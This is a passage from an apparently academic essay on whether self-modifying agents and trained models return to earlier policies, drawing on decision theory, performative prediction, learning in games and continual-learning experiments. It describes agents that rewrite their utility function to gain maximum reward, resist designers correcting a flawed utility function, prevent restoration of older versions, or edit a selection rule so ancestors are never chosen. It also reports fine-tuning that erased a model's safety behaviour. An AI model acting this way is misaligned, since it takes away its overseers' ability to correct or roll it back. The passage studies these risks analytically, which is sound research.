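| Ignorant | Its current utilities | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utilities | Its future policy | Makes only harmless changes |

A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the maximum, 1, to everything. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, this guarantees it 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. In an example from the paper, a chess program finds a bug that lets it make this change and then has no reason to win at chess. Its only remaining concern is to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. The agent would not restore it itself, since the old function can't give it more than the maximum and will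 usually give it less. A path of weak improvement leads back only if the old function would also have given it 1 at every step.

An ignorant agent does not consider how a rewrite will affect its later actions, so it rates any rewrite as equal to making no change. It may damage itself by accident. As long as it keeps its way of evaluating changes, it can return to its old policy through a series of rewrites that it rates as no better or worse than staying as it is. It can no longer return this way if the accident destroys the part of it that makes comparisons.

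The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports Omohundro. If the original policy π₁ is optimal by the agent's original utilities and beliefs, then for every history h that the agent actually reaches, and for every later policy π_t that it adopts,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here Q₁ is the expected discounted utility of an action by the original standard. So however the agent has modified itself, its next action is worth as much by that standard as the one the original version would have taken. The later policy may still behave badly in situations the agent never reaches.

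The theorem rules out harmful departures from the agent's original policy, but it doesn't cover what would happen after one. The realistic agent may move among policies that are equally good by its original standard, and it can get from any of these to any other through steps that are never worse by that standard. But if an accident gave it a new utility function, it would judge everything by the new one and protect it just as carefully. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function. For the same reason, it may resist someone who tries to restore an earlier version of it.

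The theorem also assumes that an agent's self-modifications affect what it observes only through its actions in the world. A predictor that reads the agent's code violates this assumption, so a realistic agent may have good reason to become a one-boxer before the prediction. The theorem therefore does not conflict with Soares and Fallenstein's findings.

### Agents that optimize imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents requires a perfect optimizer. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens to an agent that makes small mistakes. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose chosen action is always worth at most ε less than the best one, counting all discounted future utility. They keep the assumption about observations and let the agent modify itself in any way at any time.

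Suppose that such an agent has made its choices within this margin at the start. By time t, the expected loss from following its current policy in place of the original one can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

In the proof, a loss of δ that begins at time t counts at time 1 as only γ^(t−1) · δ, and the agent tolerates any loss up to ε. The later a loss begins, the larger it can be. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent can ever gain is 10, and losing all of that is within the bound if the loss begins at step 67 or later.

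A perfect optimizer with slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factor keeps to the same mistaken standard and does not get worse in this way. For instance, if its utilities are off by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and the discount factor is the same as before.

These are worst-case bounds for an agent that nobody corrects, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. They study how far the agent can drift, but part of their result is also relevant to returning to an earlier version. If the version in charge at time t is still an ε-optimizer in its situation, it loses at most ε by not being the original. A larger loss requires a version that is no longer an ε-optimizer, and such a version is also less likely to notice that it should go back.

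### Decision theories that recommend themselves

An agent could also use its decision theory to choose which decision theory to use. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a theory self-recommending if it permits its own use in such a choice, and self-undermining if it does not. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. A correct theory permits exactly the options that are rationally permissible, and it could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use such a theory. If the theory were self-undermining, using it would be irrational, which is a contradiction. Being self-recommending is little evidence that a theory is correct, since a theory that permits everything is also self-recommending.

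Pettigrew applies the test by treating the theories as options in a higher-level decision. The agent knows that it will choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two possible states is actual. It knows that the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, but not what they are. Expected utility theory passes because in every such problem it selects an option with the highest expected utility by the agent's probabilities, so no rival can do better by those probabilities. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives extra weight to how an option does in bad or good outcomes, fails, and so do nearly all the theories he considers for agents without precise probabilities.

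Pettigrew's result assumes that the options are independent of the states, so it does not cover, or conflict with, the case in Soares and Fallenstein where a causal agent wants to stop using causal decision theory. In that case, someone is about to copy the agent, and the agent's choice of a theory affects what the copy will do.

Self-recommendation is for theories what ratifiability is for acts, so being able to switch back doesn't affect whether a theory is self-recommending. Suppose that two theories each forbade their own use and recommended the other. Weirich might call the switch futile, but by Pettigrew's argument both theories would be wrong. Pettigrew seems to have the better case, because a theory that forbids its own use implies more than that the agent has an incentive to switch.

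### Saved versions

An agent can save a complete copy of itself before a rewrite in case the rewrite is bad. The copy makes an exact restoration possible, but it doesn't give the new version any reason to restore the old one. If the man had saved a copy of himself before his utilities changed, he would still prefer Aleppo by 11 to 10 and wouldn't restore the copy.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a search procedure, rather than the agent, decides whether to use saved versions of the agent. The system starts with one coding agent, a program built around a language model that does not change. In each of 80 rounds, the search procedure picks a parent from the archive of saved agents. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The child takes a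 coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. On the SWE-bench benchmark, only 51.3 percent of the children could, and the rest were no longer able to undo the changes made to them.

The procedure can return to any agent in the archive. According to He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, it chooses a parent with probability proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

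where s is the agent's score, c is the number of its children, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). An agent that scores 0.50 is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.20, if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine or ten children, their chances are about equal.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with three alternatives. The original agent solved 20 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and 14 percent of those in Polyglot, a second coding benchmark. The best agents that each design found had these scores:

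| Design | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Return to any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always return to the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keep the archive, but let the original agent make every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row makes the ability to go back look very valuable, but He points out that in that run every working child replaces its parent, however badly it scores. The run therefore lacks both an archive and selection by score, and either absence could explain the difference. The run also allows some going back, since the procedure discards a child that can no longer edit code and tries again from the parent.

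Selection may explain much of the improvement. In the public records, he found that a typical edit in the full SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. Across 145 edits in all the runs, the edited agent solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3 percent of the time and the other tasks its parent had failed 11.6 percent of the time, so there was no sign that edits were especially likely to fix their intended tasks. He then simulated the runs with edits whose random gains and losses averaged out to zero. The median best score was 51 percent with the archive and 24 percent without it, close to the real results of 50 and 23.

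The design that always returns to the best agent is a fairer comparison, because it keeps selection by score. It did worse than the full archive on both benchmarks. The winning line of agents on SWE-bench included two that scored below their parents, and a procedure that always picks the leader would probably have abandoned them. But 90 percent of He's simulated runs with the full archive ended between 37 and 65 percent, and the design that returns to the best agent scored 39.7 percent, which is within that range. With only one run of each design on SWE-bench, the difference could be luck. The Polyglot evidence is a little stronger, since three runs with the full archive averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

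Going back is useful here for a reason that neither Weirich nor Rabinowicz gives. Each edit may make the agent better or worse, and saving the parent version lets the procedure discard the edits that hurt and build on the ones that help. The man in Death in Damascus has no such improvements to preserve when he changes his mind.

### Who decides to go back

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search procedure rather than any agent determines whether to return to an earlier version, and the agents cannot edit that procedure. The procedure evaluates every agent by its test scores, gives every archived agent some chance of selection, and can run a stored parent exactly as it was. It therefore meets the three conditions that hold in deliberation, even though the agents may violate them.

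Later systems have changed parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An old version can then be worth returning to because of its descendants, even if its own score is low. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

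In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the instructions they use to make further edits. Across five runs of each design, the median test score with an archive was 0.710 for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and 0.372 for designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Without an archive, the medians were 0.0 and 0.116. He's objection applies here too, because in the runs without an archive each new agent replaced its predecessor whatever it scored. The 0.0 is also hard to interpret, because the original agent scored zero on the papers only because it failed to give its answers in the required format.

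In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not change how the procedure chose parents. The paper's appendix reports preliminary work on letting the system improve that part too. An agent could then change the rule so that its ancestors were never selected, and the procedure could not return to them even though they were still in the archive. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest.

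## When training makes the revision

Unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model in ordinary training doesn't write its own edits. A training procedure runs the model on data, measures its errors or rewards, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. The model doesn't have to compare its old policy with the new one. An arrow from one policy to another therefore represents a change made by the procedure, even if that change fails the model's own standard.

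Most training steps are also small, so a model that changes from one-boxing to two-boxing passes through policies that do each with some probability. The training data may depend on the current policy. A bank's model that sets interest rates affects which borrowers default, and so affects its own data, whereas a model that sorts a fixed collection of photographs gets the same data however it sorts them. Whether a model can return to an earlier policy depends largely on whether its policy affects its data.

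A model's parameters vary continuously, so they may come very close to their old values without ever matching them exactly. Many of the theorems below are therefore about returning arbitrarily close to those values.

### A fixed objective

Suppose the training data never change. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the model does with parameters θ. Training lowers it by moving θ against the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. With infinitely small steps, the parameters follow the gradient flow

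dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L(θ) · dθ/dt = −|∇L(θ)|²

Gradient flow on a fixed loss never returns a model to a point it has left. The loss changes at a rate equal to minus the squared norm of the gradient, so it never rises. If the model left a point and later came back, the loss would be the same at both times and therefore constant in between. The gradient would then be zero throughout, so the model could not have moved.

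Real training takes finite steps, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. On the loss θ², each step multiplies θ by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.25, a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. With η = 0.75 it overshoots the minimum each time, but by less and less. With η = 1 it alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and with larger steps it moves further and further away. More generally, if the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, any step size below 2/β lowers the loss at every step until the gradient is zero, which again rules out a return. (Many training methods add momentum, which carries the parameters on in their previous direction. They can then pass through the same point more than once, as a ball does when it rolls back and forth in a bowl.)

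Noise makes more of a difference. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, so each step is partly random. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025), Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues analyse a process mathematically the same as noisy gradient flow on the loss |θ|²/2 with two parameters. Its squared distance from the minimum averages σ² in the long run, where σ is the size of the noise. With probability 1, the process returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

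However, the wait for a return can be extremely long. Under the long-run distribution that Lotidis and colleagues give, the process spends e^(−R²/σ²) times as long in a small region at distance R from the minimum as in a region of the same size at the minimum. This ratio is about 1 in 8,100 when R is 3σ and about 1 in 72 billion when R is 5σ. Such a return is no evidence in favour of the old parameters, since the noise eventually carries the model everywhere.

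### Data that react to the model

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Their framework has a map D that assigns to each model θ the distribution of data that results from using it. If ℓ(Z; θ′) is the loss of model θ′ on a data point Z, then

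DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ′) over data from D(θ)

DPR(θ, θ′) is the counterpart of EU_o(o′). The first entry determines the data, just as the subscript in EU_o(o′) determines the beliefs. The second entry is the model being evaluated. A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ produces, so stable models correspond to ratifiable options. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest DPR(θ, θ), so it corresponds to an option with the highest EU_o(o).

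In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is only evidence about the prediction, whereas using a model causally affects the data. A causal decision theorist who had to choose one model permanently would therefore choose a performatively optimal one. Retraining often fails to find such a model because it treats the latest data as given and ignores how the next model will change that data.

In repeated retraining, each new model is the one with the lowest loss on the data from the previous model. This is a best-step path. Suppose that the loss is (y − θ)² and that the data have mean 1 + eθ and a fixed spread. The best model for any data set is then its mean, so each round of retraining gives

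θ′ = 1 + eθ

The number e measures how strongly the data react. Starting from θ = 0:

| e | Successive models | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … towards 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, … towards 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, … | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | none |

Unless e = 1, the stable model is 1/(1 − e), and each round multiplies the current model's difference from it by e. With e = 0.5 the difference halves each round, so the procedure never returns to a model it has left. With e = −1 the difference changes sign but keeps its size, so the procedure returns to the same model every second round.

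Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the model changes by a given amount. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient changes as the model or the data change. If G(θ) is the result of retraining on the data from θ, then

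|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) · |θ − θ′|

If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. It can't return to a model it has left, because its distance from the stable one keeps shrinking. In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition is −1 < e < 1, and the alternating case is on the boundary.

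Each assumption is necessary for the guarantee. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and every data point equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ is positive, the data are positive and the best model is −1. The data then become negative and the best model is 1, so retraining alternates between the two even if ε is tiny. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, states the theorem with the same three assumptions and notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of them fails.

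Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable model. It has the same structure as Death in Damascus, with a data source in place of Death. Every outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining therefore alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and either prediction is always wrong.

Smaller steps can stop the alternation, as caution did for Skyrms's deliberator. In the squared-loss example with e = −1, if the procedure takes one gradient step of size η on the current data instead of fully retraining, each step multiplies the difference from 0.5 by 1 − 4η. With η = 0.1, the model goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and approaches 0.5. With η = 0.5, a gradient step is the same as full retraining, so the model alternates again.

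A stable model may still be a bad one. *Performative Prediction* proves that the stable and optimal models are within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful only if the data react weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk, DPR(θ, θ), of any model.

In a simple example, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and every data point z equals 0.75 times the current model's θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ converges to 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Starting from θ = 1, this loss rises from −0.25 to about −0.14, then −0.08, and on towards 0. Each new model is the best one for the data it was trained on, but does worse than its predecessor once the data change in response to it.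 Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is similar.

### Learning against a predictor

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies trial-and-error learners that face a predictor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the situation and on the action the learner takes. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they may also depend directly on the learner's policy, including the probabilities with which it chooses actions. In one of the paper's examples, drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that cars of its type are always careful. An experiment that made the cars careful on some days and aggressive on others, at random, would not reveal this effect.

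The learners are value-based. They estimate the future reward of each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's own probability p of one-boxing. The transparent box always holds 5. The average rewards are

- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

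Two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing at every probability p of one-boxing, yet the best policy is to always one-box, which gives 10. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 gets 7.5 on average. Because two-boxing gives more reward, training lowers p. This reduces the reward for both actions, but two-boxing still gives more, so p keeps falling and the learner's average reward drops to 5.

The main theorem is that if such a learner converges to a policy, the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes with positive probability has maximum expected reward given the policy. The theorem assumes that in the limit the learner takes only the actions with the highest estimated reward, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimates would eventually show that the action was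 inferior, and it would move away from that policy. So value-based training cannot settle on one-boxing if the learner keeps exploring both actions.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out what reward two-boxing would have given. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's limiting policy must still be "weakly ratifiable", but they use this term differently from Weirich. They mean only that all the actions the policy actually takes have the same expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same action therefore meets the definition, including always one-boxing. The definition does not depend on whether revisions lead back to the original decision.

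If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists because the learner can randomize, but the learner may not reach it. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner explores with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it never mixes evenly. If it keeps exploring as ε shrinks to zero, it cannot converge.

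A softmax learner mixes, giving every action some probability and favouring those with higher estimated values more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. The paper reports simulations of a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, so the ratifiable policy is to go there with probability 2/3. Softmax learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

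Slow cooling does not always ensure convergence. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy is an even mix. A softmax learner close to that mix tends to move away from it, and they prove that the learner almost surely never converges. They conjecture the same for rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs of this game, an ε-greedy learner swung from one action to another, and each swing took longer than the last.

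Even if the policy never settles, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may settle. The paper shows that, in problems with a single situation, two or more actions can keep a positive share in the long run only if each gives the same payoff when the learner is nearly certain to take it. With the earlier payoffs in Death in Damascus, staying gives 1 to a man set on staying and going to Aleppo gives 0 to a man set on going, so staying and going can't both keep a positive share.

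An ε-greedy learner that values each city at its average reward so far, and explores less and less often, ends up spending almost all its time in Damascus, which is also what Weirich's rule recommends. While it is set on Damascus, it earns 1 a round there, and an occasional exploratory trip to Aleppo earns 9. These trips raise Aleppo's average above that of Damascus, so the learner switches. It then earns 0 in Aleppo until that average falls back to about 1, so each trip that earns 9 leads to about eight that earn nothing. The learner never stops returning to Aleppo, but as exploration becomes rarer, the share of rounds it spends there shrinks towards zero.

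These results concern learners that attach values to actions. Bell and colleagues note that learners that attach values to whole policies usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, so they can settle on one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements a learner for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans using a lower expectation, which is the worst expected payoff among the probability models the learner considers possible. Training with the same predictor and rewards can therefore produce different policies, depending on what the training procedure scores.

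### Returning by exploration

Exploration makes it easy to return to an action. Suppose that a learner rates two-boxing higher and explores with probability 0.01. If it one-boxed in the last round, it leaves with probability 0.99. If it two-boxed, it goes back to one-boxing with probability 0.01. After a round of one-boxing, the average number of rounds until it next one-boxes is

1 + 0.99 × (1 / 0.01) = 100

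The 1 represents the next round, and the other term is the average extra wait if the learner two-boxes in that round. The learner is certain to return eventually, and has a more than 99 percent chance of doing so within 500 rounds.

But this return reflects the exploration rate, not the merits of one-boxing. The same calculation applies to any action the learner explores at the same rate, including one that is worse in every state. The learner also returns only to the act of one-boxing, not to a policy of one-boxing. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, an exploratory round of one-boxing pays 0.1 on average, because the predictor responds to a policy that one-boxes 1 percent of the time. A learner with a settled policy of one-boxing would get 10.

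If exploration fades quickly enough, the learner may stop returning to earlier decisions. With an exploration probability of 1/t in round t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million rounds and never stops. With a probability of 1/t², it explores only about 1.6 times on average, however long it runs, so it eventually stops exploring.

### Learners that train against each other

When several learners train together, each one's data depend on what the others currently do. In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the player who wants a match shows heads, and y the probability that the opponent does. If each player gradually shifts towards whichever side currently pays more, in proportion to the advantage, one standard model, the replicator dynamic, gives

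dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

The product x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) stays constant along these paths, as one can check by differentiating it, so the players circle the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2. If they start at (0.8, 0.5), they pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and return to (0.8, 0.5), even though each player always moves towards the option that is currently better for that player.

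In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if some equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. The result covers a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned and favours those with high totals, while a penalty term keeps the player from committing too fully to any one strategy.

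The proof has three steps:

1. Describe the players by the differences between their running totals. What a strategy earns depends on the opponent's mix and not on the player's own, so a small region of starting points may change shape as it moves, but its volume stays the same.
2. A certain function of the totals stays constant during learning, like the product in Matching Pennies. This keeps the differences within bounds.
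3. A region with a fixed volume that keeps moving inside a bounded space must eventually overlap itself. By a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, almost every point then returns arbitrarily close to where it started.

If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the players move towards the strategies that some equilibrium uses, and the probability that they play any of the others falls towards zero. If there is only one equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it, the players converge to it and never return to their earlier mix of strategies.

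Recurrence also means that the players cannot be optimizing a common quantity. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves that no continuous quantity can keep rising, or keep falling, along a recurrent path. If it rose at first, it would have to fall again for the path to return close to its start. The proof that gradient flow never returns relied on such a quantity, the loss.

The result is fragile, however. Computers train in finite steps, and the usual finite-step version of the replicator dynamic is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(η × payoff) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that this rule moves the players away from equilibrium in games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy.

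In Matching Pennies with η = 0.5, starting again from (0.8, 0.5), the product that was constant before falls from 0.040 to 0.037, 0.033 and 0.030 in the first three rounds. The product is largest at the equilibrium and zero where a player is certain to play heads or certain to play tails, so its fall shows that the players are spiralling outwards. They still swing between heads and tails but do not keep returning close to their starting mix. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same outward drift when players learn from randomly sampled moves.

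Noise has a similar effect even if learning is continuous. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the same family of learning rules. In any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy (one without randomization) in finite time, and keeps coming close to one, though not always the same one. In the zero-sum games that were recurrent without noise, the players drift on average towards the edge of the space of mixed strategies. After they leave a given region of its interior, their average time to return is infinite.

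Noise restores returns under a fixed loss but disrupts them in zero-sum games. Lotidis and colleagues explain the contrast with a pair of two-player games. In one, each player's gradient pulls the player towards the equilibrium, which limits how far noise can carry them. In the other, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, and nothing pulls them back after noise pushes them outwards.

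### Closed groups in games

Game theorists have a close counterpart to the closed groups in the path criteria. They can represent a game as a diagram with a point for every profile of pure strategies and an arrow wherever a single player would gain by switching. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, call a closed group in such a diagram a sink equilibrium. They focus on arrows that represent best responses, which correspond to best steps. Later authors usually include every improving switch, which is closer to Weirich's paths.

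Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, for the same reason that every finite decision problem has a closed group. In Matching Pennies, all four profiles form a single cycle, which is the game's sink equilibrium. If two players only want to coordinate, each of the two matching profiles is a sink equilibrium by itself, like each of the two options in the Nice Demon problem.

Players who switch completely can't leave a sink equilibrium, so several researchers hoped that these sets would also predict where gradual learning ends up. An attractor is a smallest set of mixes towards which all nearby paths converge. Earlier researchers had shown that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, and had conjectured that the two match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disprove this conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning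 in games*.

Biggar and Papadimitriou's counterexamples depend on the difference between players switching strategies one at a time and shifting gradually together. Suppose two players are at a profile from which either would gain by switching alone, and both resulting profiles belong to the sink equilibrium. If the players switch one at a time, they stay inside it. If both shift gradually, some probability falls on the profile in which both have switched, and that profile may lie outside the sink equilibrium. By combining such cases, they construct a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. They also give a condition on small parts of a two-player game under which sink equilibria determine the attractors exactly. This condition holds in zero-sum games and several other standard classes.

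Two other recent results do not need such a condition. Cauvin and colleagues show that the set of mixes formed from a subset of each player's pure strategies is stable and attracting under noise exactly when it is closed under better replies, meaning that players who switch only to better replies never leave it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) draws on Charles Conley's theorem that dynamical systems always converge to sets in which a path can return to its starting point with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. A resting point also counts as such a set, so the theorem does not imply that learners keep moving.

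### What remains of the two criteria

With a fixed objective, the ranking of policies is the same whichever one the model currently has. If training could move directly to any policy, the ratifiable, unopposed and retrievable policies would all be those with the lowest loss. When training moves in small steps, these properties no longer coincide. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, and gradient flow from either side of zero leads to the nearer one. Both are resting points, but neither is retrievable from the other.

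Retraining on data that react to the model keeps the most from the original theory, since stable models are ratifiable options and full retraining follows best steps. But when e = −1, a model can come back without being retrievable or passing Weirich's test. Every model except 0.5 comes back after two rounds. None of these models is retrievable, because retraining from 0 reaches only 0 and 1, and retraining from 0.2 reaches only 0.2 and 0.8. Weirich's test also rejects them all, because 0.5 has a lower loss on the data from any of them, and no path leads back from 0.5, where every other model has a higher loss on the data.

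His futility argument applies only partly here. Retraining from 0 to 1 and back achieves nothing, which is a reason to stop retraining this way but not a reason to keep 0, because smaller steps would have reached 0.5, where the loss is lower.

The convergence theorem for value-based learners preserves ratifiability but does not cover paths. One can still draw arrows for the actions a learner's estimates favour, but not for exploratory moves. If exploratory moves counted, every action would lead to every other, and even a dominated action would be retrievable.

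With several learners, there can still be closed groups, but their members are strategy profiles. A player's earlier strategy may become attractive again only because the others have changed theirs, so whether the player can return to it depends on what everyone is doing. Rabinowicz's criterion requires a single closed group that revision reaches from every starting point. Gradual learning can meet this requirement when complete switching fails it, or the reverse, so an analyst needs to know the step size and the noise, as well as the payoffs, to determine which policies training can return to.

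## What experiments on trained networks show

Researchers who train real networks rarely ask about ratifiability or retrievability. They ask whether a model loses old skills when it learns new ones, and how much training it takes to get the old behaviour back. Their results are relevant to whether training can return a model to an earlier policy, but the answer depends on what counts as a return. There are three senses:

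- *The same weights.* Every parameter has its old value.
- *The same answers on a test set.* The model again gives its old answers to a fixed set of questions.
- *The same behaviour elsewhere.* The model also behaves as it used to on inputs outside the test, and responds to further training as it did before.

Restoring a network's original weights is trivial if they were saved, since reloading the file restores the old model exactly. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter, so deleting the adapter also restores the original model. But reloading a saved copy gives no evidence about where training leads. Without a saved copy, an exact return to the old weights is very unlikely, but it isn't necessary for restoring the old behavior. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the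 outputs.

The experiments below therefore concern the other two senses. Most of them also differ from the philosophers' cases because researchers bring the model back by changing its training data, so the step away and the step back have different objectives. In Death in Damascus, the same reasoning sends the man to Aleppo and then back.

### Old answers that training hides

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, to answer questions about those people, and fine-tuned it again on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. It later rose to only about 20 percent.

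To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took versions from throughout training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Versions from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and the final version scored 96 percent. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. They call this *spurious forgetting*, in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

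The changes in the weights fit this explanation. The first 150 steps moved the weights along nearly the same directions as the old fine-tuning had, while later steps moved them along very different ones. The early steps seem mainly to have undone the old fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of a Llama 2 chat model. A little fine-tuning reduced its score on a safety test from 100 percent to 0, and a similarly small amount then raised it back to about 99 percent.

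So very little training can be enough to restore a model's old answers, even when they seem to be gone judging by its test score. But the researchers chose which answers to restore and supplied examples of them. The model did not compare its old and new policies and find the old one better.

### A return without the old data

In a later experiment, a model's old answers came back while it trained only on new facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question between the groups, so that group A's home towns, for example, came from one half of the list and group B's from the other. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

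The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of the group A facts partly recovered and then slowly declined, although no fact about group A reappeared in training before the recovery. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified network. Each fact i has a key, which represents the question:

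k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

All keys share the component μ, e_i is specific to the fact, and α measures how much the keys have in common. The network turns each key into a hidden state, from which it reads off an answer. As it learns the new facts, the hidden state h_a of an old fact moves at approximately

dh_a/dt = −α · δ

where δ is the average error gradient of the new facts. This is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. The shift favours the half of the list that contains the new answers, so A's answers lose to them. But the differences between A's hidden states, which encode the individual facts, barely change.

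The recovery depends on a normalization layer, which rescales every hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose that this length is 1, the part specific to a fact also has length 1, and the common shift has length s, at a right angle to the specific part. After rescaling, the specific part has length 1/√(1 + s²), which is 0.32 when s is 3 and 0.89 when s is 0.5. Early in training, a large shift helps because it shrinks the specific parts of the new facts, which still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, a large shift weakens those too, so training reduces the shift. A's facts then become readable again. In the simplified network without normalization, they never recovered.

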